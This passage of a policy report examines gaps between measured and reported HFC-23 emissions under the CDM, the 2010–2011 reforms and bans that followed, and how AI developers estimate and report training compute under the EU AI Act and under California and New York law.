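A more formal test would plot each year's gap against that year's declared destruction and fit a straight line. A slope near zero would suggest that the declared destruction was real, while a slope near one would suggest that declaring it made no difference to emissions. Between 2015 and 2017, China and India declared 36.6 thousand tonnes of destruction, and the gap was 24.4 thousand tonnes, so about two thirds of the declared destruction was not reflected in the atmospheric measurements. Three years are far too few to fit a reliable line, and the line could not separate the effect of declared destruction from that of anything else that began in 2015.

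### The newest global figures

At a Montreal Protocol meeting in Bangkok in July 2023, the Scientific Assessment Panel compared measured and expected HFC-23 emissions for 2019. *A review of current understanding of HFC-23 emissions and contributing source processes*, an account of the presentation on a fluorocarbon industry website, gives measured emissions of 17.2 ± 0.8 thousand tonnes and expected emissions of 2.2 thousand tonnes. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same measured figure for that year, 17.3 ± 0.8 thousand tonnes.

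Emissions have since fallen but are still far higher than the reports imply. The most recent official comparison, *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) by the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, puts measured emissions at 14 ± 1 thousand tonnes a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024. For 2024, countries reported that plants making HCFCs and HFCs generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 and emitted only 1,003.

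The panel looked for other sources and found no significant one that had started since 2015. Turning HCFC-22 into the raw materials for fluoropolymers may release 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, and all the other industrial sources the panel could identify bring the reported total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes. Chemical reactions in the air add at most about 200 more. The panel concluded that a difference of about 10,000 tonnes "cannot currently be explained" and questioned whether the countries' data were complete.

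According to the reported figures, plants kept 96% of the HFC-23 they generated in 2024 out of the air. The true share was between 43% and 52% if the air measurements are right, the panel has not missed a major source, and countries correctly reported the amount generated. If plants generated more than was reported, they could have kept a larger share out of the air and still emitted the same amount.

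Between 2019 and 2023, the gap shrank from about 15 thousand tonnes to between 11.4 and 12.8 thousand tonnes, although countries reported making 15% more HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues interpret this fall as a sign that destruction may have become more effective, but they say the cause of the gap remains unclear. Adam and colleagues go further and conclude that countries have not destroyed as much HFC-23 as they reported.

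### Eastern China

Researchers use measurements from a station on South Korea's Jeju Island to estimate HFC-23 emissions from eastern China. When the wind blows from a region that releases HFC-23, the concentration at the station rises above the background level. The researchers use weather data to trace where each batch of air came from, then calculate which pattern of emissions best explains the rises.

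The table compares the results with what China reported to the Montreal Protocol, in thousands of tonnes. The measured figures are from Adam and colleagues, as given in the 2025 report by Montzka and colleagues. The reported figures are from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

| Year | Eastern China, measured | All of China, reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 1.09 |
| 2022 | 4.9 ± 0.7 | 0.64 |
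| 2023 | 5.6 ± 0.7 | 0.90 |

The comparison favours China, because the measurements cover only part of the country. Eastern China's emissions peaked at about 8.0 thousand tonnes in 2019. By 2021 to 2023 they had fallen back to near the 5.8 thousand tonnes measured in 2015, although reported destruction had risen to nearly 100%.

China's vice-minister of ecology and environment said in September 2026 that the country had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the previous five years (Zhang, 2026, *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre*). China reported generating about 19,300 tonnes in 2023. If at least 5,600 tonnes of that escaped, its plants could have destroyed no more than 13,700 that year. The figures of 17,000 and 5,600 tonnes could both be right if the plants generated more than China reported, or if much of the measured gas came from other sources.

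### Do the emissions break the Kigali Amendment?

The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries to destroy waste HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". This requirement took effect in January 2020, or later for countries that had not yet ratified. According to Adam and colleagues, in projects that the protocol's Multilateral Fund pays for, the phrase means emitting no more HFC-23 than 0.1% of the weight of the main product. Measured global emissions in 2023 were 1.1% of HCFC-22 output, eleven times that level.

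This does not show that any country broke the treaty. In *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, the head of the UN's Ozone Secretariat told Inside Climate News that neither the protocol nor later decisions define the phrase or set specific targets for cutting HFC-23. A country could emit a lot of HFC-23 and still argue that it had done what was practicable. It would have more trouble defending inaccurate reports, because countries must report their waste emissions every year.

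### What air samples miss

More than half of the world's HFC-23 emissions cannot yet be traced to a region. Estimates for all the regions that stations can observe add up to 6.1 of the 14.2 thousand tonnes emitted worldwide in 2023. There are no recent estimates from air samples for India, Russia, the United States, Mexico or Argentina. India has reported zero emissions since 2021. Russia reported zero to the Montreal Protocol for 2021, but about 1.1 thousand tonnes to the UN climate convention. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that the two kinds of report are hard to compare, partly because some countries don't subtract the gas they destroy when reporting to the climate convention.

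South Korea is the closest case to one where air samples could identify a plant. It reported zero emissions from its only relevant facility in 2023, while the Jeju measurements put the country's total at 230 ± 20 tonnes. Even there, the emissions did not necessarily come from the facility, because chip makers also use HFC-23 and the reported zero does not cover them.

Strategic operation can leave no trace in the air. Suppose project 0306 could have run at a waste ratio of 2% but stayed at 2.88% to earn more credits. At its production cap, it would have generated about 270 extra tonnes of HFC-23 a year, but if it burned them all, global HFC-23 emissions would have been the same. Air samples also would not reveal a plant that made and burned 800 tonnes but reported 892. They can expose a false total only if the plant released gas that it had reported destroying.

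Plant records can show that a particular plant was operated strategically, as project 767's daily output appears to do, but a consistent set of false numbers would pass the same tests. An instrument downwind of the plant could detect some of those false numbers, but not gas that was reported and never produced.

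## The official review and estimates of excess credits

In March 2010, Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, asked the CDM to change AM0001. It did not ask the CDM to punish any plant, and the officials who reviewed the request never ruled on whether an operator had behaved badly. Yet by the end of 2011, the CDM had cut the credited waste ratio to 1%, and the European Union and New Zealand had adopted bans on the credits.

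### From the request to the suspension

The CDM Meth Panel considered the request first and, in its 2010 note, found weaknesses in both of AM0001's limits. The cut-off ratio ignored any improvement that owners would have made without the CDM. The production cap still let a plant make more HCFC-22 than it would have without credits, possibly by taking sales from newer plants that generated less waste. The panel also found that credits gave owners a strong reason to keep old equipment running beyond its normal life. It noted that some plants burned HFC-23 for which they earned no credits, and that at least part of this burning would not have happened without the CDM. It asked for further study and suggested lowering the cut-off ratio to what the best technology could achieve.

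The Board agreed to an investigation, and in August it halted credits for five projects, Michael Szabo reported for Reuters in *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*. By 25 August it had halted credits for six projects, with more than 9 million credits at stake, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's reply to the World Bank on the Carbon Market Watch website.

Three Board members asked the plants for monthly output and sales since 2000, an explanation for any change in the waste ratio, and a statement of whether each plant had sold, stored or destroyed its HCFC-22. Sales records, unlike the monitoring reports, could have shown whether plants were making HCFC-22 that nobody wanted. But the summary the Board published in November contains no sales figures.

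### The November verdict

The CDM Executive Board had asked the panel whether AM0001 accurately represented what would have happened without the CDM. The Board states in the summary that judging how operators had tried to maximise their income was outside the panel's remit.

The panel rejected the broadest accusation, that plants were making HCFC-22 mainly to get HFC-23. It reasoned that the caps limited how much output could earn credits, and that demand for HCFC-22 was far above that amount. But it could not rule out that the credits had lowered the price of HCFC-22 and so created some extra demand. If they had, burning the HFC-23 from that extra production would not have reduced emissions.

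The panel reviewed Carbon Market Watch's evidence about individual plants and found the allegations "correct for the specific instance" but not universal. It could not tell with enough accuracy which plants had received too many credits. It still recommended revising AM0001, because it had found several ways the rules might overestimate emissions and could not rule out that this was happening.

Evidence too weak to justify penalising a particular plant can still be strong enough to justify changing a rule. If there had been an even chance that each of the seventeen plants with credits had kept its waste ratio up for the money, it would have been unfair to penalise any of them. But the expected number of plants that had done so would be 8.5, and if the plants were independent, the chance that none had would be about 1 in 131,000.

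Mistakenly taking back credits would also have cost an innocent plant millions of euros, whereas a plant that already had an incinerator could earn a third as many credits and still profit from burning its waste. Even a plant that had responded to the credits could argue that it had followed the rules.

### Why the Board released the credits

On 26 November 2010, the Board put AM0001 on hold. At the same meeting it released the credits of 12 projects under review, according to the CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 58 Press Highlights* (2010). It withheld credits from one other project because of an unrelated metering problem. CDM Watch's *UN Issues Millions of Carbon Credits* (2010) puts the release at almost 20 million credits, while Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* gives 17.8 million. CDM Watch called the decision "totally incoherent"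 because the Board had lifted the suspension just when it found a problem.

The CDM's rules help explain the decision. Three Board members could demand a review before credits were issued, but according to the UNFCCC, the review could consider only "fraud, malfeasance or incompetence" by the accredited firm that verified the report. A firm that verified a truthful report had done none of these, even if the plant had been run to earn more credits. The Board could therefore change the formula for the future, but it had no clear grounds to refuse credits already earned under the old one.

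The CDM also had no way to recover excess credits from such a plant. In October 2010, the CDM Executive Board was still considering how to deal with excess issuance, according to its *CDM EB 57 Press Highlights* (2010). The UNFCCC (2012) published a draft procedure two years later, but it covered only errors that verifiers had caused through negligence or fraud.

### The World Bank's defence

The World Bank opposed suspending AM0001. In a statement that Szabo quotes, it called Carbon Market Watch's analysis "narrow and simplistic" and said the group had ignored operating conditions and technical capacity. It argued that plants outside the CDM were less efficient, that credits did not bring in more revenue than sales of HCFC-22, and that China's total output far exceeded the amount that could earn credits. It also warned that developing countries had no other funding to destroy HFC-23.

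CDM Watch replied that the Bank was one of the largest investors in these projects and had an interest in protecting them. The credits that the Bank's fund had agreed to buy for €775 million were worth €1.76 billion at market prices in August 2010, so a collapse in their value would have erased a paper gain of nearly €1 billion. The Bank listed the purchase on its website, but the Environmental Investigation Agency complained that the Bank had not disclosed it when defending the projects.

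This interest is a good reason to check the Bank's claims, and its claim about revenue is partly right. The agency calculated that at €8 a credit and a waste ratio of 2.88%, each tonne of HCFC-22 earned €2,695 in credits, compared with a record sale price of €1,626. But China's 65% tax would cut the credit revenue to about €943, less than the sale price. Raw materials cost about €1,026 per tonne, which left at most €600 of profit from the sale. A Chinese plant could therefore get most of its revenue from selling HCFC-22 and most of its profit from credits. The Bank's claim was not true everywhere, since Gujarat Fluorochemicals in India reported that credits made up 88% of its revenue in 2007.

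China's high total output is weak evidence about any single plant, because an industry can grow while credits keep some of its older factories running. The Bank's warning about funding was more serious, because operators might go back to venting the gas if the credits stopped and nothing replaced them.

### The agency's estimate

The Environmental Investigation Agency suggested that half to two-thirds of the HFC-23 at CDM plants was unnecessary and the same share of their credits illegitimate. It compared the plants' average cut-off ratio, 2.75%, with a best practice of 1% to 1.4%. Lowering the ratio from 2.75% to 1.4% would reduce HFC-23 generation by 49%, and lowering it to 1% would reduce it by 64%. Applied to the 218 million credits issued by August 2010, these percentages give roughly 107 to 139 million excess credits.

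This is an estimate of how much waste the plants could have avoided with the best technology. A credit is excessive only if the plant would also probably have avoided the waste without the CDM. The twelve plants that Munnings and colleagues studied had an average ratio of 3.2% in 2002, before their owners knew about the scheme. Without the scheme, most would probably have continued to generate and vent far more than 1.4%. The agency's figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on excess waste per tonne of HCFC-22 than as an estimate.

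### A model of twelve plants

Munnings and colleagues asked instead how much HFC-23 each plant would have released without the CDM. They compared this amount with the plant's baseline, which is its production cap multiplied by its cut-off ratio. If the baseline is higher, the plant gets credits for reductions that never happened. If it is lower, the plant destroys some gas without credit. Adding up the differences across plants gives

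Net effect = HFC-23 credited − HFC-23 that the plants would have released without the CDM

A positive result means that the scheme increased emissions, because buyers used the credits to emit more elsewhere.

The estimates start from each plant's HFC-23 waste in 2002 and assume a rate of growth. Project 0306, for example, generated about 520 tonnes that year. If this had grown by a quarter over the next five years and then levelled off, the plant would have released 650 tonnes a year without the CDM. Its baseline was 892 tonnes, so 242 tonnes a year, or 2.8 million credits, would be excess.

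The growth rates came from Archie McCulloch, an expert on HFC-23 emissions. The high scenario uses his 2005 forecast for all developing countries. The low scenario adds the assumption that plants would gradually have installed incinerators without the CDM. The example above uses the intermediate scenario, which he suggested for a single plant. The table gives the results for 2006 to 2013 in tonnes of HFC-23, calculated with the plants' actual baselines.

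| Growth scenario | Waste released in 2013, compared with 2002 | Excess credits | Uncredited reductions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.53 times | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 1.25 times | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 2.78 times | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues concluded that uncredited reductions probably almost cancelled out the excess credits. They also tried assuming that projects 0767 and 0151, whose output had dropped sharply after they reached their caps, would have released nothing without the CDM. This changed the intermediate result to an increase of 2,736 tonnes.

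The net effect depends almost entirely on the assumed growth. The twelve plants' baselines add up to 41,527 tonnes, so a 10% lower estimate of what they would have released adds about 4,150 tonnes, or 49 million credits, to the net effect. The low and high scenarios are both hard to defend. The low one assumes that plants would have bought incinerators without being paid, but Munnings and colleagues knew of no plant in a developing country that had done so outside the CDM. The high one applies the growth of a whole industry, including its new factories, to twelve existing plants.

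The near-perfect balance in the intermediate scenario is partly a coincidence. Projects 0306 and 0011 account for 3,988 of the 5,926 tonnes of excess credits because of the model's assumption that their waste would have grown by only a quarter from 2002, when both plants were new. But both made more HCFC-22 than their caps, and project 0306 kept producing when it had no credits to earn. If neither received excess credits, the total falls to 1,938 tonnes.

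Project 0193 accounts for 3,483 of the 5,941 tonnes of uncredited reductions. The model in effect holds the plant's waste ratio at its 2002 level of 5.80%, but the plant had already lowered it to 4.06% by 2004. Using the later ratio would cut the plant's uncredited reductions from 440 tonnes a year to about 160. Both changes together give a net reduction of roughly 1,800 tonnes. That is still small compared with the baselines, but two of the three largest items in the calculation fall almost to zero and the third shrinks by nearly two-thirds.

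The estimates also depend on how HFC-23 is converted to carbon dioxide. Munnings and colleagues multiplied the net tonnage by 14,800, the newer estimate of HFC-23's warming effect. For all their cases together, this gives a range from an increase in emissions of 147 million tonnes to a reduction of 555 million. But each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earned only 11,700 credits, which allowed buyers to emit 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Counting the credits at 11,700 and the destroyed gas at 14,800 changes the low scenario in the table from an increase of 118 million tonnes to a reduction of about 11 million. The official conversion rate undervalued HFC-23, which may have made up for many of the excess credits.

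None of these scenarios settles Carbon Market Watch's main complaint. If the plants would have lowered their waste ratios substantially without the credits, they would have released less HFC-23 than the intermediate scenario assumes, and more of their credits would be excess.

### A ratio of 1% or 0.2%

In 2010, Carbon Market Watch proposed a cut-off ratio of 0.2% for every plant, as it recalled in *New proposed rules for United Nations carbon offsetting scheme undermine Montreal Protocol* (CDM Watch, 2011). In May 2011, the panel gave the Board a choice between 1% and 1.4%. According to *Note on the Proposed Methodology Revision for AM0001* (CDM Watch, 2011), the panel's draft also based the production cap on a plant's average past output instead of its highest, and deducted credits for HFC-23 that the plant failed to destroy.

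Even a 1% cut-off would remove most of the reason to generate extra waste, because hardly any plant could get below it. The dispute was about HCFC-22 output. At $7 a credit, which the panel took as the market price in late 2011, a Chinese plant would keep about $287 per tonne of HCFC-22 after tax with the panel's 1% cut-off, and $57 with Carbon Market Watch's 0.2%. Carbon Market Watch put the running cost of destruction at less than $0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is at most $34 per tonne of HCFC-22 at a waste ratio of 2.9%. After that cost, the plant would gain at least $250 per tonne under the panel's proposal and about $23 under Carbon Market Watch's.

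The lower ratio would almost eliminate the subsidy for making HCFC-22, but would leave little margin if credit prices fell. At $3 a credit, the plant would keep only about $25 per tonne and could lose money by burning the gas. The panel's ratio was more likely to keep incinerators running, while Carbon Market Watch's was better for phasing out HCFC-22 under the Montreal Protocol.

Later in 2011, the CDM Methodologies Panel considered how to encourage plants to burn waste from newer production lines that could not earn credits. Its *Approaches for AM0001* proposed raising a plant's cut-off from 1% to 1.2% if the plant burned enough of this waste to match the extra credits. For every 1,000 tonnes of eligible HCFC-22, the plant would have to burn at least 2 tonnes of HFC-23 from the newer lines to earn 23,400 extra credits.

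The panel had declined to judge operators' conduct a year earlier, but it now assumed that they would maximise their profits and looked for ways they could exploit its own proposal. In one example, a site makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on eligible lines and 2,000 tonnes on an ineligible line with a waste ratio of 2%. To qualify, the site must burn 60 tonnes of HFC-23 from the ineligible line, which generates only 40, so the operator has a reason to create more waste. The panel says that raising the ratio to 2.5% would be enough, but by its own figures the ratio would have to reach 3%. To prevent this, the panel proposed a minimum size for the ineligible lines. It also recommended monitoring their HCFC-22 output so that verifiers could check whether the reported waste was plausible.

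In *The Latest on HFC-23*, CDM Watch praised the design but asked for 0.2% and 0.3% instead of 1% and 1.2%. The CDM Executive Board adopted a revised AM0001 on 25 November 2011 (*CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011). According to Munnings and colleagues, this sixth version uses a ratio of 1%. The Environmental Investigation Agency says in *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* that the revision reduced the permitted credits by two-thirds.

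The new ratio applied only when a plant renewed its crediting period, usually after seven years. The Ulsan plant in South Korea was already due for renewal, but the Board renewed it under the old rules at the same meeting. This entitled the plant to up to 4.3 million credits for January 2010 to November 2011, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. The first crediting periods of the twelve plants that Munnings and colleagues studied ended between June 2013 and April 2016, after the plants had lost their main market.

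### The European and New Zealand bans

The European Commission announced its proposed ban on 25 November 2010 (EUbusiness, 2010), a day before the CDM Board put AM0001 on hold. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) prohibited companies in the EU's carbon market from using HFC-23 credits starting 1 January 2013. Until 30 April 2013, they could still use credits for reductions made before 2013 to cover their 2012 emissions. The ban also covered credits for destroying nitrous oxide from factories that make adipic acid, a raw material for nylon.

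The Commission could ban the credits without proving that any plant had gamed the rules. Its reasons included the high profits, which encouraged plants to produce up to their caps, and the possibility that HCFC-22 output "could be higher" than without the projects. It also argued that the countries hosting most of the plants could afford such cheap reductions themselves. The Environmental Investigation Agency described the ban as a response to evidence of "widespread fraud", but the regulation does not mention fraud, and most of the published evidence concerned strategic operation.

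New Zealand banned industrial gas offsets from its carbon trading scheme partly because no change to the CDM, including a better formula, would remove the old credits. Officials warned in a government impact statement that a large number would stay in circulation. The climate minister, Nick Smith, said the credits created "perverse incentives that may not benefit the environment", according to Eco-Business' *New Zealand bans industrial gas offsets from CO2 trade scheme*.

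The New Zealand Government's *Climate Change (Unit Register) Amendment Regulations 2011* (2011) took effect on 23 December 2011. They exempted credits already in the country's registry and those that companies had agreed to buy under earlier contracts. Munnings and colleagues date the ban to December 2012, perhaps because the New Zealand Government made a second announcement that month, *Units lacking environmental integrity to be banned* (2012).

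### Could the Board have refused?

Calel argued in July 2011 that better formulas would not solve the problem, because the Board could not credibly threaten to withhold credits. In his model, a developer first decides whether to start a project that would emit *E* tonnes. The Board then decides whether to issue credits for installing equipment that reduces emissions to a fraction *δ* of that amount.

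The project earns a profit of *π*, and the developer's next best option earns π̄ and emits a smaller amount, Ē. The equipment costs *C*, and each credit sells for *P*. Each tonne of emissions costs society *S*, and the developer bears a small share, *ε*, of that cost.

| Developer | Board | Developer's payoff | Cost to the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not produce | No decision | π̄ − εSĒ | SĒ |
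| Produces | Withholds credits | π − εSE | SE |
| Produces | Issues credits | π + PE(1 − δ) − C − εδSE | δSE |

Calel assumes that the developer would choose the project only if it earned credits, and that the project emits more than the alternative even with the equipment. The Board would therefore prefer the developer not to produce. But once production has started, emissions will be *E* without credits and *δE* with them, so the Board issues credits, as the developer foresees. Calel argues that repeating the game does not help, because a developer who always produces does best if the Board always issues credits.

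In November 2010 the Board's chairman, Clifford Mahlung, said that without the CDM there was no incentive to burn HFC-23, which is close to the same premise. The Board's decision to release credits at that meeting also fits the model, but supports it only weakly, because the limits on reviews could have led to the same decision even if the Board had wanted to refuse.

The model also leaves out the buyers of the credits, who can emit one more tonne for each credit they use. Issuing credits reduces the plant's emissions by *E*(1 − *δ*) and lets buyers emit the same amount elsewhere. Total emissions are *E* whether or not the Board issues the credits, so a Board that counted emissions everywhere would have a climate reason to give in only to the extent that the exchange rate undervalued HFC-23.

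An HCFC-22 plant can stop production after it has begun, contrary to another of the model's assumptions. If a plant was worth running only with credits, refusing them would eventually make it close, and it would then have no waste to vent. Project 0767, the plant that best fits Calel's description, cut back or stopped when its credits ran out. The threat of venting is more credible from a plant like project 0306, which could sell its HCFC-22 without credits and so falls outside the model.

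Calel thought the CDM was unlikely to commit to issuing fewer credits for HFC-23. Four months later the Board adopted the 1% ratio, but did not apply it to any plant's current crediting period. The European Union refused the credits altogether.

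## What AI developers report about training compute, and to whom

An AI model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Lawmakers use this total as a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers take on legal duties when a model's total exceeds a set amount. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. The Commission prefers it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

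AI developers, like the operators of HCFC-22 plants, have a stake in the figures they produce. The plant operators had to measure their waste gas with two flow meters, but a developer may estimate its compute in whatever way it thinks best.

### Two ways to estimate it

The first method counts operations from the model's design. A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is

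C ≈ 6 × P × D

In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the training run achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of the time waiting for data. Another of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10²³ operations.

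The result is only as accurate as the utilisation figure. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at that speed. At 40% utilisation they would perform 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's main legal threshold of 10²⁵, and at 35% they would perform about 9.0 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

### The EU threshold

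The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or learning that it will. Providers allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep track of the total, including any further training after release. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it.

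The European Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. The margin matters most near the notification threshold, where a provider whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10²⁴ does not have to notify anyone, although the true total could be as high as 1.2 × 10²⁵.

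The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but did not change the compute threshold or the notification rules. The Commission can still change the threshold without new legislation. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

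### What goes into the total

The European Commission asks providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning after the main run and the training of any earlier model whose parameters they build into the new one. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of helper models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. They may also leave out the training of a larger model used to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

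Synthetic data, which a model generates for training, can add a great deal to the total. Providers must count the compute used to generate it, including the samples they discarded. A developer that wants one trillion tokens of synthetic text and keeps one sample in ten has to generate ten trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 500 billion parameters would use 10²⁵ operations to generate them, enough to reach the threshold before any training begins.

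But if the developer publishes the data, it can leave out all of this compute. The Commission allows this because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

### Why honest figures can differ

Two people could honestly measure the same training run and get different totals, partly because one might count repeated calculations and the other might not. To adjust a model's parameters, the chips need the intermediate results from when they first ran each token through the model. Storing these takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed.

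If the chips recalculate all the intermediate results, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula would then take 1.2 × 10²⁵ on the chips. The Commission says that providers need not count the repeated calculations, so the developer could correctly report a total of 9 × 10²⁴, while an inspector who counted every operation on the chips would find a third more.

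The formula also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many large models are "sparse", meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, while counting all of them gives 5.4 × 10²⁵. The lower figure is much closer to the compute actually used. An outsider who knew only the model's full size could wrongly conclude that the developer had hidden more than 90% of its compute.

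One pitfall of hardware estimates is that after a crash, a run restarts from the last saved copy of the model, so the chips repeat work that does not appear in the token count. Another is that peak speed depends on numerical precision, though the Commission tells providers to count all operations equally. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a provider that multiplied the 16-bit peak by a utilisation figure based on the 8-bit peak would accidentally halve its estimate.

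In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss the difficulty of estimating compute for complex designs and argue for standard methods. Without standard methods, a discrepancy between two compute figures is weak evidence of false reporting unless it is too large for differences in method to explain.

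### Who sees the EU figure, and who checks it

In the EU, developers send the notification to the European Commission. *Article 52*, available on the Commission's website, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The list does not have to include compute figures, so an outsider may learn that a model has passed the threshold but not by how much. The CDM, by contrast, published each plant's thresholds and monitoring reports.

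A developer that stays below 10²⁵ sends no notification but may still have to document its training compute. The technical documentation for a general-purpose model must state its training compute, training time and energy consumption, according to Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of that part of the law. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can request the documentation. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless their model has systemic risk.

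The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes or withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request a model's source code and parameters, and access to the computers that host the model. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These powers could help to check a compute figure, especially if the Commission also asks for training logs. But the computers that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it.

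The July amendment lets the AI Office enter company premises in the EU and examine records. But this power is for supervising AI systems, the products built on models, while the duty to report compute is in the rules for the models themselves. The power also would not extend to data centres outside the EU, such as one in Texas.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for deliberately or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

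The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It also launched a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its capacity is limited. A few days before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

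The rules do not require an outside firm to check each figure before the Commission accepts it. The CDM, by contrast, had verifiers examine the measurements before it issued any credits, although the plants paid those verifiers.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold. New York's governor signed amendments to the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

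The New York law counts both integer and floating-point operations. Its total includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning. The law is less detailed than the EU guidelines about what to exclude, so the same model could have a different total under each law.

Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what New York's report must contain, including a way to contact the developer, the release date and the languages the model supports. Neither state seems to require the report to include the compute figure. A developer works out for itself whether the law applies, and nobody automatically receives the calculation.

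The heavier duties apply only to large developers. New York first defined these as companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute, but the amendments replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue threshold is $500 million, the same as California's. A developer above 10²⁶ operations can't avoid the revenue test by adjusting its compute estimate, and revenue is much easier than compute to check against company accounts.

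Davis Polk reports that a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law, and that both the office and the attorney general can take action against large developers. The federal government could challenge both states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

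The federal government used to require developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under Executive Order 14110 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Which way the incentives point

An HCFC-22 plant below its limits only had a reason to overstate its HFC-23 waste, but AI developers can have reasons to overstate or understate their training compute, depending on who receives the report.

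A developer near a threshold may want to report less compute to a regulator. Increasing training compute from 9.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations triggers all the EU's extra duties, and a further increase to 5 × 10²⁵ adds none. The incentive to understate is therefore concentrated just above the threshold. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have to hide about 97% of them to get below the EU's threshold.

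Two provisions make a false compute figure less useful to a provider. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue openly that the model is unusually harmless and should be exempt.

Investors, customers and rivals also give developers reasons to misreport. A developer that wants to look powerful may exaggerate its compute, and one that wants to look efficient may understate it. A company that has obtained chips in breach of export controls has a reason to hide how many it used. A single company might prefer to give the regulator a low figure and investors a high one, so checks need to look for errors in both directions.

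### A smaller run or a smaller number

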